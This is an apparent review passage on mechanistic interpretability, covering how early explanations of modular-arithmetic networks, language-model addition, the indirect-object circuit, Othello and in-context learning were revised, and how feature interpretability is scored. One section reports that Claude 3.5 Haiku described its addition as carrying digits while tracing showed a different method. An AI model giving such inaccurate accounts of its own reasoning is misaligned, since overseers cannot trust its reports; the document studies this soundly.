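In both histories, most of the early measurements held up. Networks put numbers on circles, a few frequencies carry the computation, and units in the shuffle networks draw on particular representations. The main change was to the account of the non-linear inner layer. Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues measured this layer's inputs and outputs, and described the step between them as multiplication, as the textbook mathematics would suggest. Familiarity seems to have influenced the explanations most where there was least evidence. For shuffles, the mathematics also came early. Chughtai and colleagues thank two colleagues for a conversation at a party that sparked the project and for seeing the connection to representation theory.

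Textbook mathematics was still a good place to start, for reasons unrelated to readers. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, point out that a standard theory of classifiers would predict a 96-dimensional arrangement for addition with 97 numbers, but networks learn a two-dimensional circle. They calculate that the 96-dimensional arrangement fits the data only slightly better, while the circle incurs a much smaller penalty for large weights during training. So the circle probably reflects more than mathematicians' preferences.

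A tidy network can also look illegible when it is analyzed with the wrong familiar mathematics. Networks that multiply numbers and keep the remainder seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the use of a Fourier transform designed for addition. The transform designed for multiplication shows only a few frequencies. The networks multiply by adding exponents. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves 5. Before anyone tried the other transform, these networks could have been mistaken for an example of an alien decomposition.

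The revisions show that an explanation can be elegant, familiar and well supported and still be wrong about an important step. They don't show that networks compute in ways people can't follow, because the later accounts also use human mathematics, such as rectangles under a curve, remainders, cosets and the corners of regular shapes. Most of this mathematics is older than computers. The revisions are also only weak evidence that other networks are legible, because researchers chose these tasks for their well-understood mathematics.

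Some of the disagreement was only about the level of description. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem can describe both clock and pizza networks, just as two programs can use the same method with different code. But a disagreement is about more than level if the accounts predict different results for some input or intervention. The clock and pizza accounts predicted different results for the pair (1, 7). The matrix and coset accounts, at least as their proponents stated them, predicted different results when the absolute value replaced the ReLU. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed account.

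The networks that researchers set aside may matter more than these disputes. Zhong and colleagues limited their main comparison to networks whose numbers lay almost perfectly on circles. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met this strict standard. Some of the others may have narrowly missed it, and the simple waves that McCracken and colleagues found across many training settings may account for more of them. But in some of the excluded networks, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for later work.

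## Do language models run the tidy algorithms first attributed to them?

Language models learn from ordinary text, so their tasks don't have a textbook solution as modular addition does. Researchers have still explained several of their abilities with short algorithms, which others have since re-examined. Four abilities have been studied long enough to compare: adding two numbers, working out who received a drink, following a board game, and learning a task from examples.

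### Adding two numbers

A person who adds 36 and 59 on paper adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries the 1 and adds the tens. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* whether language models use a general method like this or memorise the answers, and concluded that they do neither. The team studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3 8B. By swapping activations between problems, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama 3 8B's performance on arithmetic. In the circuit's middle and late layers, about 200 units per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough for most problems.

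Most of these units implemented a rule of thumb. One was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others were active when, for example, the first number was even. On 226 − 68, many units each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. To test the idea, they worked out which heuristics applied to a problem and switched off the matching units. In one model, switching off 25 such units per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of important units at random left it much higher.

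Each heuristic in the bag is still legible. Nikankin and colleagues drew up the list of heuristics by looking at the units' activity, and counted a unit as following a heuristic if its activity overlapped enough with the heuristic's pattern. They could classify 91% of the important units this way and could identify no pattern in the rest. They acknowledge that the categories are human ones and may not be those the model uses.

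Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, then proposed a single algorithm for GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B, close relatives of the models in the earlier study. They found that these models store the numbers from 0 to 99 on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. To add two numbers, the model would turn each circle as in the clock account of small networks. For 36 + 59, the circles would give:

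| Steps in the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 3, 5, … |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0, 5, 10, … |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 5, 15, 25, … |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95, 195 |

The line separates 95 from 195. The smaller circles help distinguish neighbouring numbers, which are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100 but 36 degrees apart on the circle of ten. The small networks need several frequencies for the same reason.

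To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted the helix's approximation of the right one. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.2. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.3, a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix by 6.1, and a polynomial by 3.1. But the statistical summary did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, so the helix probably doesn't fully describe how the models represent numbers. Human expectations also influenced the account, since the researchers chose the circle of 100 partly because people count in tens. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into the helix of the sum, which was also missing from the first account of the small networks. They too suggest that this step uses trigonometric identities.

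### One sum through two pathways

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced part of the model with a more interpretable approximation, drew a graph of how its features influence one another on a given prompt, and checked the main links by intervening on the original model. On 36 + 59, the graph showed two pathways working in parallel:

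1. In the rough pathway, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
2. In the precise pathway, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers suppressed the feature for numbers ending in 6, and the model answered 98. We would expect this if the precise pathway now added 9 to 9 while the rough one was unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

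The precise pathway serves the same function as the circle of ten, and the rough pathway serves the same function as the line and the largest circle. So the heuristics and the helix partly describe the same computation. They don't match completely, because Haiku also has features for numbers that start with particular digits, and these features don't correspond to a position on any of the circles.

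When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced that conversation too and found the same two pathways as before. The model's explanation is the most legible one available, and most readers would find it plausible, but it describes the wrong algorithm. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this is probably because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do sums internally without such guidance.

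### Six months after August

Language models also store the months of the year on a circle, with December next to January. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. They found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in any other sum, and only later converts 14 into February. The obvious hypothesis had been that it moves six places around the circle.

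They first used distributed alignment search to find where the model holds the month, the number of months to add and the result. Then they copied activations between tasks. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model never answered with a month and gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, including some where it answered 114 instead of 14. That error makes sense if the model uses circles of up to 100 steps, because 14 and 114 have the same position on all of them.

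Feucht and colleagues also narrowed down the missing step, finding that 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the units there, do much of the adding for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other units of this kind in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Each unit belongs to one circle and, on its own, looks like one of Nikankin's heuristics. For example, a unit from the circle of ten may respond to both 06:00 and 16:00. But together, the units of one circle produce a vector that points to the position of the sum. On the tasks with months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 seem to multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other, which is at least the kind of operation the clock's trigonometry requires.

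The result also helps explain the model's mistakes. When it answered a question about months incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the interventions, and went wrong in converting that sum (30 in this example) into a month.

It was therefore wrong to describe these models as carrying the 1 or moving around the circle of months. The heuristics explanation left out the structure that the units share, and the clock explanation left out the units themselves.

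### Who got the drink?

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. They chose this task partly because a simple algorithm can do it. The algorithm lists the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining name. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues attributed most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one word to another.

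The main groups of heads match the steps of the algorithm. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) steer later heads away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

But two groups did not fit the algorithm. Negative name movers pushed against the right answer, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they keep the model from being too confident. Backup name movers seemed to contribute nothing to the answer until the experimenters disabled the regular name movers and the backups took over their work. The researchers reported both groups, and also reported that their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests.

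*Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a more general explanation of the negative heads. They attend to an earlier word in the text that the model is about to predict, and they lower its score. Normally they attend to "Mary" far more than to "John". When the experimenters replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers, this difference almost vanished, falling to 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. Disabling the name movers therefore also removes some of the suppression of "Mary", which looks like a repair.

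Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, extend this idea to other heads in the circuit. If we only ever compare an intact model with a damaged one, we can't tell a spare part that switches on from a part that was always working against the signal we removed. Ahmad and colleagues instead weakened the signal by degrees and fitted a line:

contribution = baseline + gain × remaining signal

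Suppose a head has a baseline of 1 and a gain of −2. With the full signal (1), it contributes −1 to the right answer. With half the signal it contributes 0, and with none it contributes 1. A head that acted as a spare would instead stay at its usual level until the signal fell below some threshold. Of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2 small, seven responded linearly to the signal, all with a negative gain. The evidence suggests that these seven heads constantly counteract the signal, whereas the word "backup" implies an engineered reserve that waits for a failure.

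### A circuit that outlived its description

The algorithm fails on sentences that mention both Mary and John twice, because its second step removes both names and leaves nothing to output. But when researchers tried such sentences, the circuit could still find the right name using the same heads, possibly because the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the place where the sentence mentions John again. They would then suppress whichever name is there, rather than every name that occurs twice. The two rules give the same answer on ordinary sentences, but "remove the duplicates" sounds more like an algorithm.

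It is also hard to say how much of the model's behaviour the 26 heads explain, because the circuit's score depends heavily on how experimenters disable the rest of the model (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections between heads, but tested it by replacing the output of whole heads with an average over about seven sentences per template.

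The size of a circuit depends just as much on how faithful it has to be. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a circuit from a conventionally trained model needed 1,000 connections to reach 85% faithfulness on this task, 4,000 to reach 90% and 16,000 to reach 95%. A circuit from a model trained to withstand adversarial inputs reached 95% with 2,000. For the conventional model, a circuit small enough to read leaves out a good part of the behaviour.

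In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest group of heads that carries the answer, meaning that copying their activations from another sentence makes the model give that sentence's answer. They tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads. The smallest group had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. At a stricter threshold, the number for one model went from two to three and back during the second half of its training, so even an accurate list of heads may hold only for one model at one point in training.

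A coarser description seems to hold more widely. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports small groups of directions that control the answer in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. Reversing these directions reversed the choice of name in all six models. The directions lie at two places, the second mention of the subject and the end of the sentence. Removing them at both places reduced the models' scores to at most 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, but removing them at only one usually left much of the ability intact.

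Those are also the places where Wang's main heads operate. The first account therefore seems broadly right that the model detects the repeated name where it recurs and uses this at the end to choose the other name. But it left out some of the parts involved and was probably wrong about the rule for removing names.

### Keeping track of a board

In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match that board.

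Researchers at first needed a non-linear method to read the board from the internal activations of a network trained to predict Othello moves, because a linear one did poorly at telling black discs from white. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in 2023 that a linear method works well for telling whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Colour is the obvious category for a person looking at the board, but ownership is more useful to a network that predicts moves for both sides, because the same rules then apply on every turn.

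These results suggested a neat account in which the model updates a picture of the board and applies the rules of the game to it. A 2024 report, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, supports the idea that the model keeps such a picture, but describes many local rules for updating it rather than a single procedure. One such rule might be that if the opponent has just played A1 and already holds C1, then our disc on B1 now belongs to the opponent. The network seems to have learned many of these special cases instead of the single rule for all squares and directions that a programmer would write.

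The first account therefore correctly identified what the network represents but didn't fully explain how the network computes it. This gap matters less for Othello than it would for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues point out that local rules can reliably predict legal moves on a board, whereas no set of heuristics is likely to cover every possible sum.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

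A language model will often continue "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:" with "slow". It has picked up the task from two examples, an ability researchers call in-context learning. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues traced most in-context learning to induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. If a text has mentioned "Professor Okafor", the head will predict "Okafor" the next time "Professor" appears.

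This mechanism is very legible, but literal copying can't produce "slow", which hasn't appeared yet. The account therefore relied on induction heads also matching and completing looser patterns. Later work identified another type of attention head, function-vector heads, whose combined output represents a task such as "give the opposite". Adding this output to an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task.

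Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve language models in 2025. Disabling function-vector heads impaired the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt more than disabling induction heads did, especially in the larger models. The two types are related, however, because many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

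Part of the disagreement is about what in-context learning means. Olsson and colleagues mainly measured how much better a model predicts words late in a text than early ones, and copying names and phrases helps a lot with that. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on tasks demonstrated by examples. For such tasks in larger models, Olsson and colleagues appear to have identified the wrong heads as the main cause. Their account may still be right for repeated text and for an early stage of training.

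Even an attention head with a well-understood function may serve a different one in another circuit. In the circuit for John and Mary, Wang and colleagues found induction heads that help detect the repeated name rather than copy the next word.

### Are the failures just easier to remember?

We can't estimate from four famous cases how often first explanations fail. A wrong explanation makes a better story than a correct one, and a researcher who repeats an experiment and gets the same result may not publish it.

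He and colleagues provide something closer to a success rate. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they audited 223 claims about circuits and about a mechanism for refusing requests. They recorded each claim in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected to need, and established 220 of them. But the claims were narrow, for example that some group of at most three heads is enough to carry an answer. None of the revisions to the account of GPT-2 would count against a claim like that, because they mostly changed the explanation of what the heads were doing.

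The selection of examples can also favour tidy explanations. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The other prompts never received a first explanation, so they will not appear in a list of explanations that were later revised.

Some clean accounts have held up, including the claim that language models add using circles based on the number ten. Feucht and colleagues found the circles using plain sums, then used them to steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, tasks they had not used to find the circles. They had to amplify the signal tenfold, so other parts of the model probably contribute too. The circles based on ten were also a better explanation than a circle of twelve months, which many readers would have found more natural.

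The interventions were essential to this result. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that periodic patterns appear in the number representations of all the language models examined, but that only some models arrange numbers so that a linear rule can sort them into groups. Whether a model does so depends on its training data, its architecture, the training algorithm and how it splits text into pieces. A researcher who relied on the periodic pattern alone could credit a model with a structure it lacks.

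## How is the interpretability of a feature measured?

Explanations of language models rely heavily on feature labels such as "Texas" or "numbers ending in 6", so researchers need to measure how well a label fits a feature. They have compared features with a fixed list of concepts, tested what people can predict about the features, and later replaced the people with language models. These methods all measure whether a feature's activity follows a pattern that someone can recognise or put into words. Finding out what the network does with the feature takes separate experiments.

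### A list of concepts and a rotated layer

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated single units in image classifiers. The images for one unit usually had something in common, but so did the images that lay furthest along a random direction, which mixes all the units in a layer. The researchers concluded that single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures. If so, anyone who labels a unit has chosen one of many equally meaningful directions.

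Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this with a collection of images that came with labels for more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to objects such as lamps. For each unit, they found the areas where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared them with the areas that showed a given concept:

overlap = (area where the unit is highly active and the concept is present) ÷ (area where at least one of these is true)

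They called a unit a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Other thresholds gave much the same ranking of networks. A layer's score was the number of different concepts for which it had a detector.

When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units, this number fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The network's accuracy stayed exactly the same, because the next layer can first undo the rotation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a stricter test, in which the upper layers were retrained on the rotated activations. The network then classified 51.7% of scenes correctly, compared with 51.9% when the upper layers were retrained without the rotation.

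Results from Szegedy's group suggest that a unit's label is arbitrary, while those from Bau's group suggest that training places some human concepts on individual units, so that the network's own axes are special. Part of this conflict probably comes from differences between their tests. Someone who looks at the few images that activate a direction most strongly, and can describe them in any words, will find a theme for almost any direction. A direction is less likely to match one of a fixed set of concepts across a whole collection of images.

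Bau's result also shows that legibility is distinct from performance. A rotated layer's low score is evidence that its axes are harder for people to interpret, but not that the layer works less well.

A unit can also score badly because the list is too short. In the first layer of one network, human raters accepted 37% of the labels that the method chose, but 82% of the labels that other people wrote. The list had too few words for the simple colours and textures that these units detect. In the fifth layer, where more units detect objects and their parts, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels.

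A network's own units aren't necessarily the most legible directions. Bricken and colleagues had a member of their team rate units and sparse autoencoder latents on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for units, meaning the rater could not even guess what a typical unit represented.

### What can people predict?

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to predict a unit's activity. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Someone who guessed would be right half the time.

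The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine vision models. With natural images as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, and this rate hardly varied between models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, even though the largest had 13 times as many parameters and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

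Even the 80% depended on an easy test, because the two new images were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply, even when the stronger image still activated the unit more than about 99% of the collection did. When the examples were synthetic images that a program had designed to activate the unit, accuracy dropped almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most, but could predict little about the rest of its activity.

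Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with this task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which should tell participants almost nothing. Participants were still right 60% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the model ViT-B/32, presumably because the remaining examples showed them what the unit did not respond to. In the earlier study, people had scored higher on ResNet-50 (83%) than on ViT-B/32 (80%). But ViT-B/32's score is about 26 points above its new baseline, compared with 23 points for ResNet-50, so the order reverses.

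Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw examples of a feature and either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active, or described the feature in their own words. The researchers analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about features from six vision models. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for a model trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose models of similar size.

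Participants were most confident when they described the features of DINOv2, one of the newer models. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least with each other. This is an example of the gap between feeling and skill that Trout warned about.

A model's performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable its features were. Features were easier to interpret in models whose features responded to small areas of an image, and in models whose broad categories resembled people's. Six models are too few to be sure of either pattern. But if the pattern for categories holds, these experiments partly measure how closely a network's categories match people's, and a network with equally orderly but different categories would score lower.

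### The automated score

Human experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, and a single sparse autoencoder can have far more latents. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to do the work instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents a procedure modelled on theirs as the classical one. The research group EleutherAI calculated that a later version of the procedure could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300.

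The details vary, but a typical procedure has four steps:

1. A program runs the network on a large collection of texts and records where the latent is active.
2. A language model reads some of the texts with the strongest activity and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A judge, also a language model, receives the description and a set of new texts. It predicts which of them activate the latent.
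4. The program compares the predictions with the latent's real activity.

In the version that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes, the result is a simple proportion:

score = (new texts on which the judge is right) ÷ (all new texts)

Bills and colleagues had used a more demanding test, in which the judge had to predict how active the unit was on every token (a word or part of a word). The score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

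The score depends heavily on which texts the judge sees. Suppose that a latent is active on 1,000 texts out of a million. It is strongly active on 300 texts about rivers, and weakly active on 700 about electric currents, traffic or blood. An accurate description would be "things that flow". But the describing model sees only the strongest examples and writes "texts about rivers". If the latent is active on every text about a river and the judge always recognises one, the results are:

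| New texts | Active texts the judge gets right | Inactive texts the judge gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of the most active, 5 inactive | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| 10 typical active texts, 10 inactive | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 65% |
| All one million | 300 of 1,000 | 999,000 of 999,000 | 99.93% |

The description misses 70% of the active texts, yet two of the three scores are nearly perfect. The score on all one million texts is particularly misleading, because a judge that always answered "inactive" would get 99.90%.

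Published tests have often resembled the first row. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a protocol in which the describing model sees five of the twenty most active fragments, and the judge then gets five other highly active fragments and five random ones. Bricken and colleagues noticed that many units seem to respond to only one thing when researchers look just at the top examples, so they sampled from the whole range of activity. Their descriptions fitted strong activity better than weak activity.

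In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measure a latent's interpretability without writing a description of it. A judge reads five texts and must pick out the one that does not activate the latent. They calculate a separate score for each tenth of the latent's activation range, so a good result on strong examples can't hide a bad one on weak examples. The judge still has to notice what the other four texts have in common, so a latent with no recognisable theme will fail this test too.

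A judge might pass without reading the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents and their scores. In these tests, the judge sees a short text with some tokens marked and has to say whether they fit the description. The site had cropped the texts that activate a latent around the token with the strongest activity, so that token was usually the ninth of 17. A simple rule of answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts, while the language models used as judges averaged 83.8%. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. Under a more cautious assumption about where they were, the rule was still right 88% of the time.

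The judges probably didn't use this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested another judge on texts cut at random points, where the shortcut doesn't work. Its predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.33, and the correlation fell to 0.01 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the latents. The descriptions therefore contain information, but a score means little unless we know how well a judge could do without them.

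The automated score still depends on human concepts. EleutherAI reports that language models describe features much as people do. This similarity makes the models good substitutes for people, but it also means they are likely to give a low score to a feature that people would struggle to describe.

### Clean descriptions of muddled features

A description of a feature can fit every text in a large collection and still be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found units in BERT that seemed to encode a single, simple concept when they looked at the sentences that activated each unit most, but the pattern changed when they took the sentences from a different dataset.

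The rotated coordinate u from the earlier example shows how this can happen. It adds up how French and how legal a text is. Hardly any text in a collection of French novels is legal, so the texts with the highest u are the most French, while in a collection of English contracts they are the most legal. A researcher with only one of these collections would find a clear, familiar label and have no reason to doubt it. An alien decomposition can therefore look legible, and the same effect may have made Szegedy's random directions look meaningful. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

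Sparse autoencoders can produce a different error, called feature absorption. Suppose that a network represents "animal" as the direction (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1). Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so it has the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder can rebuild this activation in two ways:

| Latents used for a text about a dog | Strengths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
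| One combined latent (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training penalises the total, so it favours the combined latent. The "animal" latent is then active on texts about cats and horses but inactive on texts about dogs. Chanin and colleagues (2024) proved in *A is for Absorption* that, for such pairs of features in general, absorption leaves the reconstruction perfect and lowers the penalty, provided the narrower feature sometimes occurs.

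This problem may barely lower the automated score. The description "animals" fits all the texts on which the latent is active, and a few randomly chosen inactive texts will seldom include one about a dog. But anyone who used the latent to find texts about animals would miss all the ones about dogs.

A latent can also seem to have no theme because nobody has thought of the right one. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. One was mostly active on letters and another on digits. The third followed no obvious rule, but it turned out to respond to strings that decode to ordinary text. A rater who didn't think of decoding the strings would have marked this latent as uninterpretable.

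### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked what score latents would get if there was nothing to find. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. As a control, they also used a trained model but replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

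In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

The latents explain much of this. A random network can't understand a text, but it gives a token the same vector each time it appears, and its later layers preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to pick out individual words. A latent that is active only on the word "papers" is about as easy to describe and predict as a latent can be. In the control, a token gets a different vector each time, so even this pattern disappears.

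The descriptions sometimes made such latents sound more sophisticated than they were. For one latent in a random network, the three strongest examples all contained "Stark", as in "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". The describing model wrote that the latent was active on nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

A good automated score therefore shows that a latent's activity follows a pattern that a language model can describe. It doesn't show that the network learned the pattern in training or uses it for anything. If a random network gets the same average score as a trained one, the trained network's average isn't evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomising the network. These autoencoders scored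 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

Heap and colleagues suggest that a sparse autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly, since all such a network does is preserve the identity of words. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. They also found a difference between trained and random models that the average score hides. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider variety of words, and some of them still score well. In random models, latents still respond mostly to one or a few words, and those that respond to more tend to score worse. This suggests comparing trained and random networks only on latents that respond to many different words.

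Other researchers had already found clearer differences between trained and randomized models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model whose weights they had shuffled. Many of its latents responded to single tokens, and they could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is very different from language. They expect rare patterns in language, such as the concept "serendipitous", to line up with meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork isn't necessarily rare.

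Bricken and colleagues' strongest reply is based on a feature's effects. An autoencoder learns only from a layer's activations, with no information about how later layers use them. If switching off a feature for Arabic script makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, the match between the feature's description and its effect must come from how the network uses the feature, not from patterns in the training text alone. Automated scores based on activity don't test this use.

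## Do features that people can name do more of the network's work?

Researchers who study a network through its named features assume that those features account for much of its behavior. The most direct test is to alter both legible features and others, then compare the effects. In the tests so far, altering legible features has had a slightly larger effect at best, and sometimes a smaller one.

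### Removing selective units

Early studies of image classifiers drew attention to single units that respond to one class of image, such as cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether these units matter more than units with a confusing mix of responses. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

selectivity = (average activation for its top class − average for all other classes) ÷ (sum of the two averages)

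A unit that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.6. A unit active only on cats scores 1, and one equally active on every class scores 0. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed.

Morcos and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.095) between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger image classifier, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others. They warned that methods built around highly selective units may be misleading, but they measured selectivity only for whole classes.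 A unit that detects fur is easy to name and could still score low, because many animals have fur.

A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), measured accuracy on each class separately. If a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common classes and a unit matters for only one of them, removing that unit lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then fails on every image of that class. The reply found that some units do matter for particular classes, and that removing units hurts those classes more than removing random directions does. For overall accuracy, the difference between units and random directions was small.

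Redundancy is another problem, because if three units all detect cats, removing one may change little even though the network relies on the group. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity seemed beneficial when they removed many units together. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead, rewarding or penalising selectivity while the network learned. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), more selectivity made networks better at withstanding adversarial images, while less selectivity helped them cope with natural disturbances. Whether selective units help may therefore depend on the kind of disturbance the network faces.

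### Good descriptions, little effect

Written descriptions have done no better than the selectivity index. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions that Bills and colleagues had generated for units of GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 units from the best 0.6%, whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. When a sentence contained something that fitted the description, the unit was active only 64% of the time. Only half of the words that activated a unit fitted its description. One unit described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

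Huang and colleagues then swapped activations between sentences. If the units described as responding to verbs encode the verb, swapping their activations should change which verb the model writes next. On most tasks, this worked about as often as swapping randomly chosen units, though units described as responding to numbers did better.

The swaps worked much more often when the researchers chose units by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words in the test sentences, rather than by reading the units' descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20% of units chosen by activity accounted for 80% of the causal effect. So the written descriptions were part of the problem, because they were a poor guide to the units' activity.

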